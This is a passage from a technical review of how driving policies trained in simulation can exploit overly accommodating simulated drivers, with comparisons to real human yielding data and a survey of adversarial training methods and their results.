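Here *W* is the probability that a recorded driver in the ego vehicle's position would have followed that path, given how the others were moving. Drivers rarely continue into a conflict when the other car is not slowing, so *W* is small in those cases. Conditioning on the path therefore understates how often the other car would fail to slow if the ego vehicle simply went ahead.

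For example, suppose an ego vehicle is about to enter a roundabout aggressively, and a driver already on it would yield 70% of the time. Suppose recorded drivers complete such an entry 50% of the time when the other driver yields, but only 1% of the time when the other driver does not. Recordings of completed entries then contain 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 cases of yielding for every 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 cases of not yielding, so a conditional model trained on them would predict yielding 99% of the time. A planner relying on that model would put the chance of the other driver not yielding at about 1%, when it is actually 30%.

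Tang and colleagues demonstrated the effect with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths met. One stood in for a human-driven car and was travelling at 8 m/s. The other, the robot car, was travelling at 5 m/s and was set to accelerate at 5 m/s² until it reached 10 m/s. If the human car held its speed, the two would reach the point about an eighth of a second apart. When they calculated the conditional prediction, both cars followed a version of IDM with random variation. In that prediction, the human car always yielded and never collided. When the robot car carried out its plan regardless, the human car sometimes failed to yield, and when it did yield, it began slowing much later than predicted.

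A network can develop the same fault without its designers intending it. Trajectron++, an existing prediction model, receives the ego vehicle's whole six-second plan before it predicts the first two seconds of other drivers' movements. Tang and colleagues measured how much each part of the plan contributed to those early predictions. The last four seconds should contribute nothing, since other drivers cannot react to what has not happened yet. But that part of the plan accounted for about 40% of the plan's total contribution, judged by the error in final position.

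Blocking the faulty input reduced this to almost zero, but it made the model score worse on one standard measure of accuracy. Compared with a version that received no plan, the faulty model improved by 13.4% on that measure and the corrected one by only 4.8%. A contest based on this measure would rank the faulty model higher. The researchers did not test whether the error caused crashes when a planner used the model.

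Reinforcement learning among cars controlled by SMART avoids this error. The simulator moves the cars step by step, so their reactions cannot depend on what the ego vehicle will do later. But a similar bias can come from cues that the recordings leave out. A human driver may enter a tight gap only after making eye contact with the person behind, whereas SMART receives only the vehicles' positions, headings and sizes. In its data, entering the gap would appear to be enough to make the other driver yield. A policy trained against SMART would then gain nothing by waiting for a signal.

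### Mistaking luck for control

Some methods even let a planner choose the other drivers' behaviour along with its own. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) examined models that treat states, actions and rewards as one sequence. To choose an action, the program uses the model to find a sequence with a high total reward. In that sequence, the action may be poor but the other drivers happen to behave favourably.

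They illustrate this with two actions. The first scores 10 or −10 with equal probability, for an average of 0. The second scores 6 or 4, for an average of 5. A program given a target score of 10 will always take the first action, because only that action can produce it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would choose the second, because it maximizes the average score.

In a driving version, the ego vehicle followed a car that braked hard half the time and sped up the other half, with no warning. The ego vehicle could brake at only 1 m/s², so it had to leave enough space in advance. Decision Transformer, one of the sequence models, crashed every time the lead car braked if the researchers set its target reward to the highest in its training data. With a lower target it avoided every crash, but was slower when the road ahead was clear.

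Villaflor and colleagues solved this by training separate models for the ego vehicle's behaviour and for the rest of the traffic. Their planner tests each possible behaviour against each predicted future and picks the one whose worst result is best. It had no crashes in the car-following test and scored nearly the same as the best hand-tuned controller.

This method depends on the model being able to predict the bad outcome. Here the training data came from IDM controllers with different levels of aggression, some of which had crashed into the lead car. If the data had contained only safe encounters, the worst predicted future might still have been safe.

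### Sampling several reactions before a merge

A planner that considers only the worst case can also wait too long, because it is always possible that another driver won't yield. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) instead weigh several possible reactions by their probability. Their planner generates many variations of its current plan and groups similar ones. For each group, SMART produces several random continuations of the traffic, one step at a time. The planner uses these to estimate the chance of a collision and adds a large penalty if that chance exceeds a set limit.

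This method also favors edging forward to test other drivers' reactions before committing to the merge. If edging forward would show whether the driver behind intends to yield, the predicted reactions become easier to tell apart and the estimated risk falls.

In nuPlan, Mustafa and colleagues compared this planner with four simpler versions that also used SMART. The table shows the results for 20 on-ramp merges among drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative.

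| What the planner predicts | Collisions | Average merge time |
|---|---|---|
| Several reactions to each plan, with probabilities updated along the way | 0 of 20 | 8.3 s |
| Several reactions to each plan, with fixed probabilities | 3 of 20 | 9.1 s |
| Only the most likely reaction to each plan | 4 of 20 | 7.5 s |
| Reactions to the previous plan only | 5 of 20 | 7.8 s |
| Behaviour that does not depend on the plan | 2 of 20 | 11.5 s |

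The three versions that predicted reactions to a plan but did not use the full method crashed most often. Mustafa and colleagues attribute this to overestimating how likely the approaching car was to yield. The result for the version that used only the single most likely reaction fits the earlier concern about running SMART that way, because doing so leaves out the minority of drivers who keep going.

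Twenty merges are too few to measure safety, however. A planner with a true collision rate of 14% would have about a 5% chance of completing all of them without a crash, and the difference between zero and three collisions could easily be due to chance. For merges into an adjacent lane, the reported success rates are 75% for the full method and 37.5% to 62.5% for the others. Several of these percentages are impossible with the stated 20 runs but would fit 16. The other drivers were also variants of IDM, so the results do not show how people would respond to being tested this way.

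Sampling can also miss rare failures. If 1% of drivers would not brake, there is an 82% chance that the driver brakes in all 20 sampled reactions. The planner would then rate the merge as safe, even if SMART had the probability right.

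## Do real drivers yield as the models do, and have exploits reached the road?

People usually make room for a car that cuts in, and they rarely need to brake hard. They differ from IDM cars most clearly in an emergency, when they start braking later. They can also change lane or speed up instead of braking. A policy trained among IDM cars may therefore manage most merges on real roads but handle the closest ones badly.

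### When people start to brake

*A Gradual Takeover Strategy of the Active Safety System* (2019) examined 249 normal and 77 dangerous cut-ins, using video and brake pressure to find when the driver behind pressed the brake. Most drivers began braking when the other car reached the lane line, and very few began earlier. nuPlan's IDM cars behave fairly similarly, ignoring a vehicle until it enters their lane. But people can ease off the accelerator before braking, which the brake data would not show.

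A driver who brakes just as the other car reaches the line must have noticed it slightly earlier. The driver behind gets this warning if the policy drifts towards the line, but not if it swerves across.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes a simulated "competent and careful" human driver. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes how this driver responds to a cut-in. The driver perceives a risk once the other car has moved about 1.1 metres sideways, which puts the side of a typical car just over the line. The driver then slows gently, at 0.4 m/s², for 0.75 seconds, after which braking builds to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds. The driver does not start emergency braking if a collision is more than two seconds away.

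In the earlier 12-metre cut-in, this driver would stay about 5.6 metres clear, compared with 9.9 metres for the IDM car with capped braking. The difference matters more at higher closing speeds. In the faster merge that Kesting and colleagues simulated, at 80 km/h in front of a car doing 110, the IDM follower avoided a crash, but the regulation's driver would hit the merging car at about 23 km/h, despite having nearly the same maximum braking. (Both calculations assume that the driver perceives the risk at the moment of the cut-in and that the car ahead holds its speed.)

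The regulation's driver is a standard for judging automated cars, not an average motorist. A driver who is tired or looking at a phone would do worse.

### How hard people brake

Most cut-ins require far less than emergency braking. Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Why Studying Cut-ins?*, used highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They selected 3,787 lane changes, in 458 of which the gap to the car behind was under 10 metres when the lane-changer began to move sideways. From four seconds before that moment to one second after it, the following driver's strongest braking averaged only 0.12 m/s². In the two seconds after the lane-changer crossed the line, the follower's changes of speed added up to about 0.3 m/s, counting both braking and acceleration. (The paper gives no units, but highD records speeds in m/s and accelerations in m/s².)

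A driver could produce changes this small just by easing off the accelerator. IDM would brake much harder. With the parameters of the earlier example, a follower at 25 m/s would brake at 8.7 m/s² for a car 10 metres ahead, even if that car were pulling away at 2 m/s. If the gap had grown to 15 metres by the time the car entered the lane, the follower would still brake at 3.4 m/s².

People can respond so mildly partly because a car that cuts in closely is often travelling faster than the one behind. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied cut-ins recorded by Waymo's automated cars in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*. When a vehicle cut in front of the Waymo car itself, the gap was not closing at the moment of entry in 91% of cases. When a vehicle cut in front of a human driver, that driver typically slowed by only 1.4 km/h over the next two seconds.

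Human drivers thus tend to tolerate a short gap for a while, whereas an IDM car starts to restore its preferred distance at once. A policy trained among IDM cars learns that the follower soon drops back after a merge, so it can slow down for traffic ahead without much risk. With a human driver behind, slowing down could be dangerous even after a merge that seemed to go well, because the follower may still be 10 metres back.

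### Drivers who change lane or speed up

A driver on the main road can also make room by moving to another lane. Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations*, note that earlier research mostly studied yielding instead. They collected several hours of merging data on US highways and used it to tune two models that can either stay in lane or move over. The IDM cars in nuPlan and Waymax cannot move over, so they are less accommodating than people in this respect. On its own, that would make a policy less likely to force its way in.

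Other drivers refuse to make room for a merging car. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020) sorts the drivers around a merging car into "courteous" and "rude". The rude ones tended to accelerate after passing the merging car. The merging driver slowed down, especially sideways, and completed the merge with a gap of about 5 to 7 metres. The final gaps were nearly the same with courteous drivers, so the gap after a merge is a poor sign of who gave way.

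Gaps also vary from place to place. *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023) cites measurements of merges below 60 km/h at three Dutch motorway sites. The mean distances, including the length of the leading car, were 12.6, 13.4 and 36.1 metres. At the first two sites, the standard deviation was almost as large as the mean. A driver model tuned at one site could be wrong at another, and a model with a single fixed setting would be wrong about many drivers at all three.

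The most important figure for a policy that forces its way in is the share of drivers who would hold their speed or close the gap. Recordings of completed merges cannot provide it because, as in the earlier roundabout example, people who doubt they will be let in usually wait. A fair estimate would have to include merges that people started and abandoned, or come from an experiment in which the merging car's behaviour did not depend on the other driver.

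### Ordinary car-following on Interstate 24

IDM brakes too hard for cut-ins but drives too smoothly in steady traffic. *EnduRL* (Poudel, Li and Heaslip, 2023) compared simulated accelerations with 172,000 real ones from I-24 MOTION, a dataset of traffic on an interstate in Tennessee. The simulated drivers followed IDM with its usual settings and added random variation. Of the simulated accelerations, 92% were within 0.5 m/s² of zero, compared with 68% of the real ones. The real accelerations ranged from −3 to 3 m/s².

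The settings explain part of this difference. The formula capped acceleration at 1 m/s², so before any random variation was added, the simulated drivers could not speed up as sharply as some real drivers did. The result also depends on the simulated traffic, since cars in a steady stream have little reason to change speed. Still, the comparison shows that a developer who uses the standard settings will get much calmer traffic than that on Interstate 24.

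Poudel and colleagues then tested automated cars designed to smooth out congestion. They gave each simulated human driver between 10 and 30 sudden accelerations or decelerations every six minutes, a frequency taken from the recordings. Earlier controllers became less safe, efficient and stable, and sometimes did worse than traffic with no automated cars.

This suggests that the controllers depended on IDM's smoothness. The tests may exaggerate the effect, however, because the researchers drew the strength of each disturbance uniformly between −3 and 3 m/s². Five in six disturbances were therefore stronger than 0.5 m/s², while most real accelerations are weaker. The tests also concern sudden changes of speed, so they do not show whether the controllers relied on other drivers to yield.

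### A reward-based driver model and real lane changes

At least one driver model besides IDM also fits people poorly. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) rebuilt the reward-maximising driver model from a 2018 paper on Sadigh and colleagues' planner and tested it on highD.

Researchers tried to fit a separate set of reward weights to each of 5,581 lane changes to the left. The weights covered speed, position in the lane, the edges of the road and distance to other cars. The procedure failed for 2,302 of the lane changes, usually because the weights would have rewarded the driver for departing from the desired speed.

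For the other 3,279, the researchers put the fitted driver model back in the situation it had learned from and gave it the exact future movements of the surrounding cars. The human had changed lane safely every time, but the model did so in only 40% of cases. It collided in 27%, left the road in 15% and stayed in its lane behind another car in 18%.

Even when the model did change lane, it left smaller safety margins than the human drivers. Its time gap to the car ahead averaged 0.85 seconds, compared with 1.05 seconds for the humans. The difference in time to collision was larger. Siebinga and colleagues report its inverse, which averaged 0.47 per second for the model and 0.19 for the humans, corresponding to about 2.1 and 5.3 seconds.

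Many of the collisions happened because the reward measured danger only by distance, so a human who moved close to another car during a safe lane change appeared not to mind collisions. The fitting procedure therefore gave collision avoidance a low weight, and the simulated driver ran into the car ahead. The model also planned only a fifth of a second ahead, which the researchers list as a limitation.

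The smaller margins would not encourage a planner to force its way in. Siebinga and colleagues note that a planner using this model would overestimate how aggressive people are and could become too cautious. Predicting the wrong manoeuvre is more dangerous, for example if the planner speeds up because it expects a car to stay in the next lane and the car then pulls out. But a forced merge depends on predicting how drivers respond when someone cuts in front of them, and the study tested only drivers who were changing lane themselves.

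### Do people treat automated cars differently?

Even a perfect model of how people drive around one another might be wrong about how they drive around an automated car. Alhuraish and colleagues looked for such a difference by comparing cut-ins in front of Waymo cars with those in front of nearby human drivers.

| | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
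| Median gap | 7.6 m | 9.6 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |
| Median slowing by the car behind in the next two seconds | 2.4 km/h | 1.4 km/h |

People left a typical gap about two metres shorter in front of the Waymo car. Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Some drivers may deliberately take advantage of a car they expect to give way. Others may have learned that it brakes reliably and correctly concluded that a shorter gap is safe.

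A car that cuts in faster than the car behind it is pulling away, so a shorter gap is less dangerous than it looks. The paper instead describes the larger speed difference as a higher closing speed and treats it as support for deliberate exploitation. The researchers found a similar difference in gaps when they included only cars behind travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, but they did not also match the cut-ins by speed advantage. The closest cut-ins were rarer in front of Waymo cars, which does not fit a simple account of drivers bullying them.

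The distances need some caution. The median smallest distance during the manoeuvre is 12.1 metres, which is more than the median gap at its start. This is impossible if both were measured bumper to bumper, as the paper states they were.

How closely people follow an automated car also matters, because it determines how much time they have to react if it brakes. Wen, Jian and He, in *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, compared 264 recordings of people following Waymo cars with 1,376 of people following human drivers. They divided the drivers into aggressive and non-aggressive groups and inferred each group's preferences. At 12 to 16 m/s, the non-aggressive drivers preferred to stay 22 to 28 metres behind a Waymo car, but only 14 to 20 metres behind a human driver.

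The Waymo recordings do not establish that people keep further back from automated cars, even though this result suggests it. About 56% of the classified drivers behind Waymo cars were in the aggressive group, compared with 29% behind human drivers. The average time gap across both groups was about 2.5 seconds behind either kind of car. The researchers also formed the groups separately for each kind of leading car, so "aggressive" may not mean quite the same thing in both cases. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a study led by Wen that found shorter time gaps behind automated cars.

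### How drivers might adapt to an exploit

People who meet the same automated car repeatedly can learn its habits. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an online game in which a participant and a virtual self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer had the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds, earning 13 cents a round minus one cent for every two seconds they took.

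For 18 participants, the self-driving car always backed off if they drove onto the bridge out of turn. For another 37, it backed off once but retaliated in the next round by blocking the bridge for 18 seconds, sounding its horn to show why. About 15% of each group never took the car's turn. Among the rest, those whose car always yielded kept pushing in once they found they could, and one called it "completely submissive". Most of those who faced retaliation stopped after a few rounds.

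The participants exploited the yielding car as a learning policy exploits IDM cars, by finding a response that never failed and using it to earn more. People would probably be more careful in real traffic, since the game carried no physical danger and the stakes were a few cents. But it shows how quickly drivers can change their behaviour when their opponent is predictable.

A policy that forced its way into real traffic would set off a similar process with the roles reversed. Drivers who recognised the car might start leaving it more room, which would keep the exploit working to their disadvantage. Or they might close the gap to keep it out, as some do with pushy human drivers. Retaliation worked in the game because each participant met the same car again. Motorists rarely meet the same stranger twice, but the cars in a robotaxi fleet look alike and run the same software, so experience with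 one carries over to the rest.

Even a small change in drivers' willingness to give way could matter. In the earlier break-even example with a crash penalty of 200, forcing a gap raises the policy's expected reward only while fewer than about 0.5% of drivers fail to brake in time. If the share rose above that, a policy with fixed weights would keep forcing gaps even though doing so lowered its expected reward. Ordinary training would not prepare the policy for this change, because the simulated drivers do not remember how it behaved in earlier episodes.

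### Tests with people

The most direct way to check for an exploit is to let the policy drive among real people. Most published tests so far have not closely resembled real traffic. In the 2016 user study by Sadigh and colleagues, people in a driving simulator tended to respond as the planner intended. Siebinga and colleagues describe several later tests of such planners, including one from 2018 by Sadigh's group, as much like a video game. Participants saw the road from above on a screen, with no feeling of motion and no risk of injury. Whether they let a car in or refused, they might react differently at 100 km/h on a real road.

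*CommonRoad-Game* (Bi and Wang, 2026) presents a simulator in which a person drives with a keyboard or a steering wheel and pedals. In a demonstration, a human driver cut in front of an automated car and stopped. The automated car braked to a halt behind the human when IDM controlled it. It changed lanes instead when controlled by a second planner, which assumed that the human would continue at the same speed and heading.

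Neither planner had learned its behaviour, and the demonstration was not a study with a group of participants. The human also cut in on the automated car, which is the reverse of a forced merge. The simulator could still be useful for testing learned policies because it keeps simulated time close to real time. In the researchers' timing test, the two differed by at most about 0.09 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for a simple version without this control. A 2-second error would make it impossible to measure human reactions that take about one second.

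In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 2,843 disengagements recorded during road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. In each, a human supervisor took over from an automated car. From these they rebuilt two sets of 100 cases in the CARLA simulator. In one set, a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road. In the other, a driver overtook the automated car and cut back in sharply.

The researchers used the experience of a policy they had already trained in CARLA to train a network that predicted how other road users would move. They then looked for the moment in each real case when someone did something to which the network had given almost no probability. In one example, the network predicted that a pedestrian would yield, but the pedestrian sped up. The policy's simulated traffic had evidently not prepared it for this behavior.

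Zhou and colleagues trained the policy further on fewer than 5% of the cases. In some episodes, the person who had caused the problem repeated the recorded behaviour. In others, that person followed a reactive model with random variation. The resulting policy had no collisions in the pedestrian tests and collided in 6% of the cut-in tests. A policy trained only on exact replays collided in 45% of the pedestrian tests and 42% of the cut-in tests.

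This supports the idea that practice with people who do not yield can correct a policy's expectations. But the researchers trained and tested the policy in CARLA, and different software was driving the cars when the supervisors took over. The disengagements therefore cannot show that a learned exploit had reached the road.

### Why an exploit could go unnoticed on the road

None of these studies links a collision or complaint on a public road to a policy that had exploited its simulated drivers. This would be hard to show even if such cases were common. An investigator would need to know which driver models the policy had trained against and what the policy was planning in the seconds before the incident, and would then have to test the same policy among different simulated drivers. Usually only the developer could run that test.

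A safety layer can also hide the problem. This is separate software that checks a learned policy's plans and overrides any that look dangerous. If the policy tries to force its way into a gap and the safety layer cancels the manoeuvre, the record shows an abandoned lane change or sudden braking. The policy itself is unchanged, so the behaviour may reappear if the developer relaxes the check. A safety layer that predicts how the driver behind will respond could even make the same mistake as the policy, if it assumes that this driver will brake as promptly as an IDM car.

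Other drivers would usually hide the exploit too, by braking. Suppose a policy forces a merge once every 1,000 kilometres and one driver in 5,000 fails to brake in time. The fleet would then average one such collision every 5 million kilometres, with a 37% chance of driving that far without any. Zhou and colleagues cite a US average of 47,000 kilometres per disengagement. Over that distance, the policy would force 47 merges, with about a 99% chance that the other drivers would prevent a collision every time. A supervisor in the car might see no reason to intervene.

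When a collision did happen, people would probably blame the driver behind, who is also at fault under nuPlan's rule. A company could therefore report few at-fault collisions even if its cars regularly cut in too closely. Its overall crash rate might also be lower than human drivers', because automated cars can avoid many other kinds of crash.

The braking that a policy causes would be easier to detect than collisions, which are rare. Waymo's public recordings track the vehicles around its cars, so researchers could use real traffic to make the comparison suggested earlier, between the braking that human drivers cause and the braking that policies cause. Harder braking behind the Waymo cars than behind human drivers would be a sign of forcing, though it would not prove that training against simulated drivers caused it.

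## What does training against adversarial drivers achieve?

If simulated drivers are too accommodating, a developer can replace one of them with an adversary, a driver model chosen or trained to make the policy fail. The policy then has to do well against the worst driver it could meet:

max over π of [ min over *d* in *D* of *J*(π, *d*) ]

Here π is the driving policy, *d* is the other driver, *D* is the set of drivers the developer allows, and *J* is the policy's expected total reward. The inner part finds the driver that gives a policy its lowest expected reward, and the outer part picks the policy for which that lowest reward is highest. Researchers call this a minimax objective.

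Control engineers had long treated disturbances as an opponent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks that control simulated walking and swimming robots. An adversary pushes the robot at chosen points, such as its feet, and receives the robot's reward with the sign reversed.

### The allowed set decides the result

In the earlier example, taking the contested gap earns 1 point if the follower brakes and loses 200 if the cars crash. If waiting scores zero and *D* includes a driver who never brakes, the worst result of taking the gap is −200, so the best policy under the minimax objective never takes it. On a busy ramp, such a policy might never merge. This holds even if only one real driver in a million never brakes, because the minimax objective ignores how common each driver is.

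Now suppose that *D* contains only drivers who fail to brake up to a certain share of the time, with the worst driver failing exactly that often. The earlier break-even point was a failure rate of about 0.5%, so the policy takes every such gap if the limit is 0.1% and none if it is 1%. The developer's choice of limit in effect determines the policy's behaviour.

Limiting how late the adversary can react would give a more useful result. If the following driver always brakes at 6 m/s² but may start up to two seconds late, the policy in the earlier cut-in example must leave a gap of at least 12.1 metres. It can still merge, but only where a human who reacts slowly could brake in time. None of the driving studies below defines its adversary this way.

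Most of them keep the adversary close to recorded traffic instead. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which introduces a method called ADV-0, limits how far the adversary's distribution of paths may depart from that of a model trained on recordings. The most harmful adversary within such a limit has a simple form:

P(path, adversary) ∝ P(path, recorded traffic) × exp(−*J*/τ)

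*J* is the reward the policy would earn if the other driver took that path. A lower temperature τ makes the adversary favour harmful paths more strongly.

Suppose the policy scores 1 if the follower brakes and −10 if it does not, and the temperature τ is 5. If the traffic model gives a 3% chance of not braking, the adversary fails to brake 22% of the time. But if the traffic model gives a zero chance, the adversary always brakes, however low the temperature, because multiplying a zero probability leaves it at zero. An adversary built this way on IDM, or on a learned model that always picks its most probable movement, would keep the yielding it was meant to remove.

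ADV-0 proves that a policy's performance in real traffic can fall only a limited amount below its performance against the adversary. The proof assumes that real traffic, like the adversary, is close to the traffic model, which is in doubt when real drivers may not yield. The permitted loss is also large. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can score more than 100, but a divergence of 0.0001 between the adversary and the traffic model allows a loss of about 140.

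### One round of training

Pinto and colleagues alternate between the two players. They hold the adversary fixed while the robot's policy improves, then hold the policy fixed while the adversary improves, and repeat. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, adapted the idea to driving scenes from Waymo's recordings, using a lightweight simulator called MetaDrive. One round works as follows:

1. The program picks a recorded scene and keeps its first second unchanged.
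2. A prediction network proposes 32 paths that one chosen opponent might follow over the next eight seconds, each with a probability.
3. The program compares every path with the ego vehicle's last five drives through the same scene. A path's score is its probability multiplied by the share of those drives it would have hit, with slightly more weight on early collisions.
4. The opponent follows the path with the highest score while the policy drives, and the learning algorithm updates the policy from the rewards.
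5. The program adds the new drive to its record, so that the next attack is aimed at the policy's current habits.

Suppose one path has a probability of 5% and would have hit the ego vehicle in all five drives, while another has a probability of 20% and would have hit it in one. Ignoring timing, their scores are 0.05 and 0.04, so the program picks the first path, which is less likely but hits more often. The program can only choose from the 32 proposed paths.

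CAT keeps the opponent's network fixed and changes only the choice among the paths it proposes. ADV-0 also retrains the network to propose more paths on which the current policy performs poorly. CAT's practical advance was speed, because training requires thousands of attacks. It prepares each one in about 3 seconds, compared with about 150 for STRIVE, an earlier method.

### Crashes and progress

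A policy can avoid most crashes by hardly moving, so a fair test must also measure progress. Zhang and colleagues trained policies in four ways on 400 scenes and tested them on 100 others. In the ordinary scenes, the other cars replayed their recorded paths. In the attack scenes, CAT generated a new attack against each policy.

| Training traffic | Route completed, ordinary | Crashes, ordinary | Route completed, attacks | Crashes, attacks |
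|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 72.9% | 19.9% | 63.5% | 43.3% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 62.4% | 15.6% | 56.7% | 30.3% |
| Attacks prepared before training | 68.9% | 17.2% | 63.5% | 37.0% |
| Attacks on the current policy (CAT) | 72.5% | 13.4% | 67.6% | 28.2% |

CAT cut crashes by about a third in both kinds of traffic without an obvious loss of progress. The hand-written attacks also reduced crashes, but the policy trained against them completed about ten percentage points less of its route in ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues call that policy over-conservative and blame attacks that did not resemble real driving.

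Route completion can understate a policy's timidity, because a policy that crashes less often also gets further. We can correct for this roughly by assuming every crash ends the scene halfway along the route. In ordinary scenes without a crash, completion would then average 79% for the replay-trained policy, 76% for the one trained with CAT and 65% for the one trained against hand-written attacks. By this estimate CAT made the policy slightly more timid, but the three-point difference is small compared with the variation between training runs.

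Unavoidable attacks are a suspected cause of timid driving. If the ego vehicle will be hit whatever it does, every action earns the same penalty and the policy learns nothing about avoiding a crash. It may learn only to stay away from places where such attacks happen. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds to the minimax objective the condition that at least one policy must be able to get through the scene safely.

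In a test, a hand-written expert driver that knows in advance where every other car will go could not escape about 4% of the attacks proposed by the original network. After the network was retrained to prefer attacks that the expert survived, the figure was 0.13%. The attacks remained severe, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds. But an expert that knows the future can escape attacks that an ordinary driver could not, so some of the remaining attacks may still be impossible for the policy to escape.

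Mei and colleagues then trained policies on 382 Waymo scenes and tested them on 98 others. Their full method also predicts which scenes the current policy would fail in and trains on those more often.

| Training traffic | Route completed, ordinary | Crashes, ordinary | Route completed, attacks | Crashes, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 73.7% | 18.7% | 65.8% | 40.3% |
| CAT attacks | 75.7% | 16.0% | 67.7% | 35.8% |
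| Escapable attacks | 77.8% | 14.8% | 70.1% | 33.3% |
| Escapable attacks, with more practice on likely failures | 79.3% | 11.8% | 71.7% | 31.4% |

The full method outperformed replay in all four columns. Halfway through training, it created a new attack in nine out of ten episodes, yet the policy did not become overly cautious. Under the same rough correction as before, the completion rate in ordinary scenes without crashes rises from 79% to 83%.

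These results give little support to the idea that motivated the work, that inescapable attacks make policies timid. If they did, the policy trained on unrestricted CAT attacks should have made less progress than the replay-trained one, but it made slightly more. Switching from CAT attacks to escapable ones reduced ordinary crashes by only 1.2 points, less than the standard deviation of either result. Most of the improvement over CAT in ordinary crashes came from choosing which scenes to practise.

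Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, worry about a different kind of attack, one that is physically possible but extremely unlikely, and they also expect it to make a policy too cautious. Their method, SAGE, trains one network to prefer aggressive paths and another to prefer realistic ones, then averages the two networks' weights in any proportion. During training, the aggressive network's share and the frequency of attacks both rise over time, so that the policy does not forget how to drive in normal traffic.

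Training on near misses avoids the problem of inescapable attacks, because each near miss ended without a crash. University of Michigan (2026) reports that training on real and simulated near misses, together with crash data, improved safety by up to 90%.

Even the best policies in both tables crashed in about one in eight ordinary scenes, each only nine seconds long. Some of these crashes probably happened because the replayed cars could not brake. But policies this weak can improve a lot with any extra practice, and adversarial training turns a few hundred recorded scenes into thousands of different ones. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the added variety rather than the adversarial driving.

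An experiment that varied ADV-0's temperature suggests that the adversary's hostility also affects how well the policy learns. The trained policy did better at a moderate temperature than at a high one, where the adversary picks its paths almost without regard to the harm they do, or at one near zero, where it always takes the most harmful path. The researchers suggest that so hostile an adversary overwhelms the policy before it has learned to drive.

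### Overfitting to one adversary

An adversary is another driver model, and a policy can adapt to its particular behavior as it would to IDM's. Pinto and colleagues kept retraining their adversary for this reason, but that may not be enough. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north. When the wind stops, it still leans and may fall over. Similarly, a policy whose adversary always cuts in from the left could learn to watch the left and neglect the right.

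They showed the problem by swapping adversaries between training runs that differed only in their random starting points. Each robot did well against the adversary it had trained with but very badly against the others, so the reward at the end of training overstated how robust the robot was.

Their solution is to train several adversaries at once. At the start of each episode, the program picks one at random, and only that adversary learns from the episode. If the robot specialises against one of them, another can do better by attacking differently. The researchers relied on random starting weights to make the adversaries differ, with no explicit reward for being different. Robots trained against three adversaries performed well against adversaries from other training runs.

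The next table shows how training with an adversary changed the robots' average reward, compared with training without one, when the researchers altered friction and body mass. The half-cheetah is a two-dimensional running robot, and the ant is a four-legged one.

| Robot | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | −7% | +73% | +71% |
| Half-cheetah | −1% | +5% | +12% |
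| Ant | 0% | +2% | +2% |

A single adversary was useless or slightly harmful here, while a population of adversaries helped one robot a lot and the others modestly. In a second set of tests, with friction altered separately for different parts of the body, a single adversary helped the hopper and the ant, and a population added almost nothing for the ant. The hopper's results in those tests peaked at around three adversaries, possibly because the researchers kept total practice constant, so adding adversaries left less for each.

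The driving methods here vary their attacks in other ways. ADV-0 draws attacks at random, with harmful ones more likely, and Mei and colleagues keep up to five earlier attacks for each scene. ADV-0 also reports a cross-play test, in which policies trained in four kinds of traffic were each tested in five. The table shows how often they crashed, averaged over six learning algorithms.

| Training traffic | Replay | Hand-written attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | ADV-0 attacks |
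|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 20.9% | 31.0% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 37.4% |
| Hand-written attacks | 20.1% | 27.9% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 33.1% |
| CAT attacks | 18.3% | 26.1% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 33.2% |
| ADV-0 attacks | 15.9% | 21.7% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 28.9% |

The ADV-0 policies crashed least in every column and made the most progress. In replayed traffic they completed 74% of the route, compared with 69% for the replay-trained policies and 68% for policies trained on hand-written attacks. Hand-written attacks therefore caused much less timidity, if any, in this study than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

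The results in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* show little overfitting to the attackers used in training, although the paper describes the other policies as doing well against their own attackers and worse against unfamiliar ones. Compared with replay training, CAT training reduced crashes by 5.5 points against CAT's own attacks and by 3.2 to 4.9 points against the other three attackers. Training on hand-written attacks helped more against CAT than against hand-written attacks. Either overfitting is mild in these driving scenes, or the four attackers are too similar to reveal it.

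### Attackers and drivers who decline to yield

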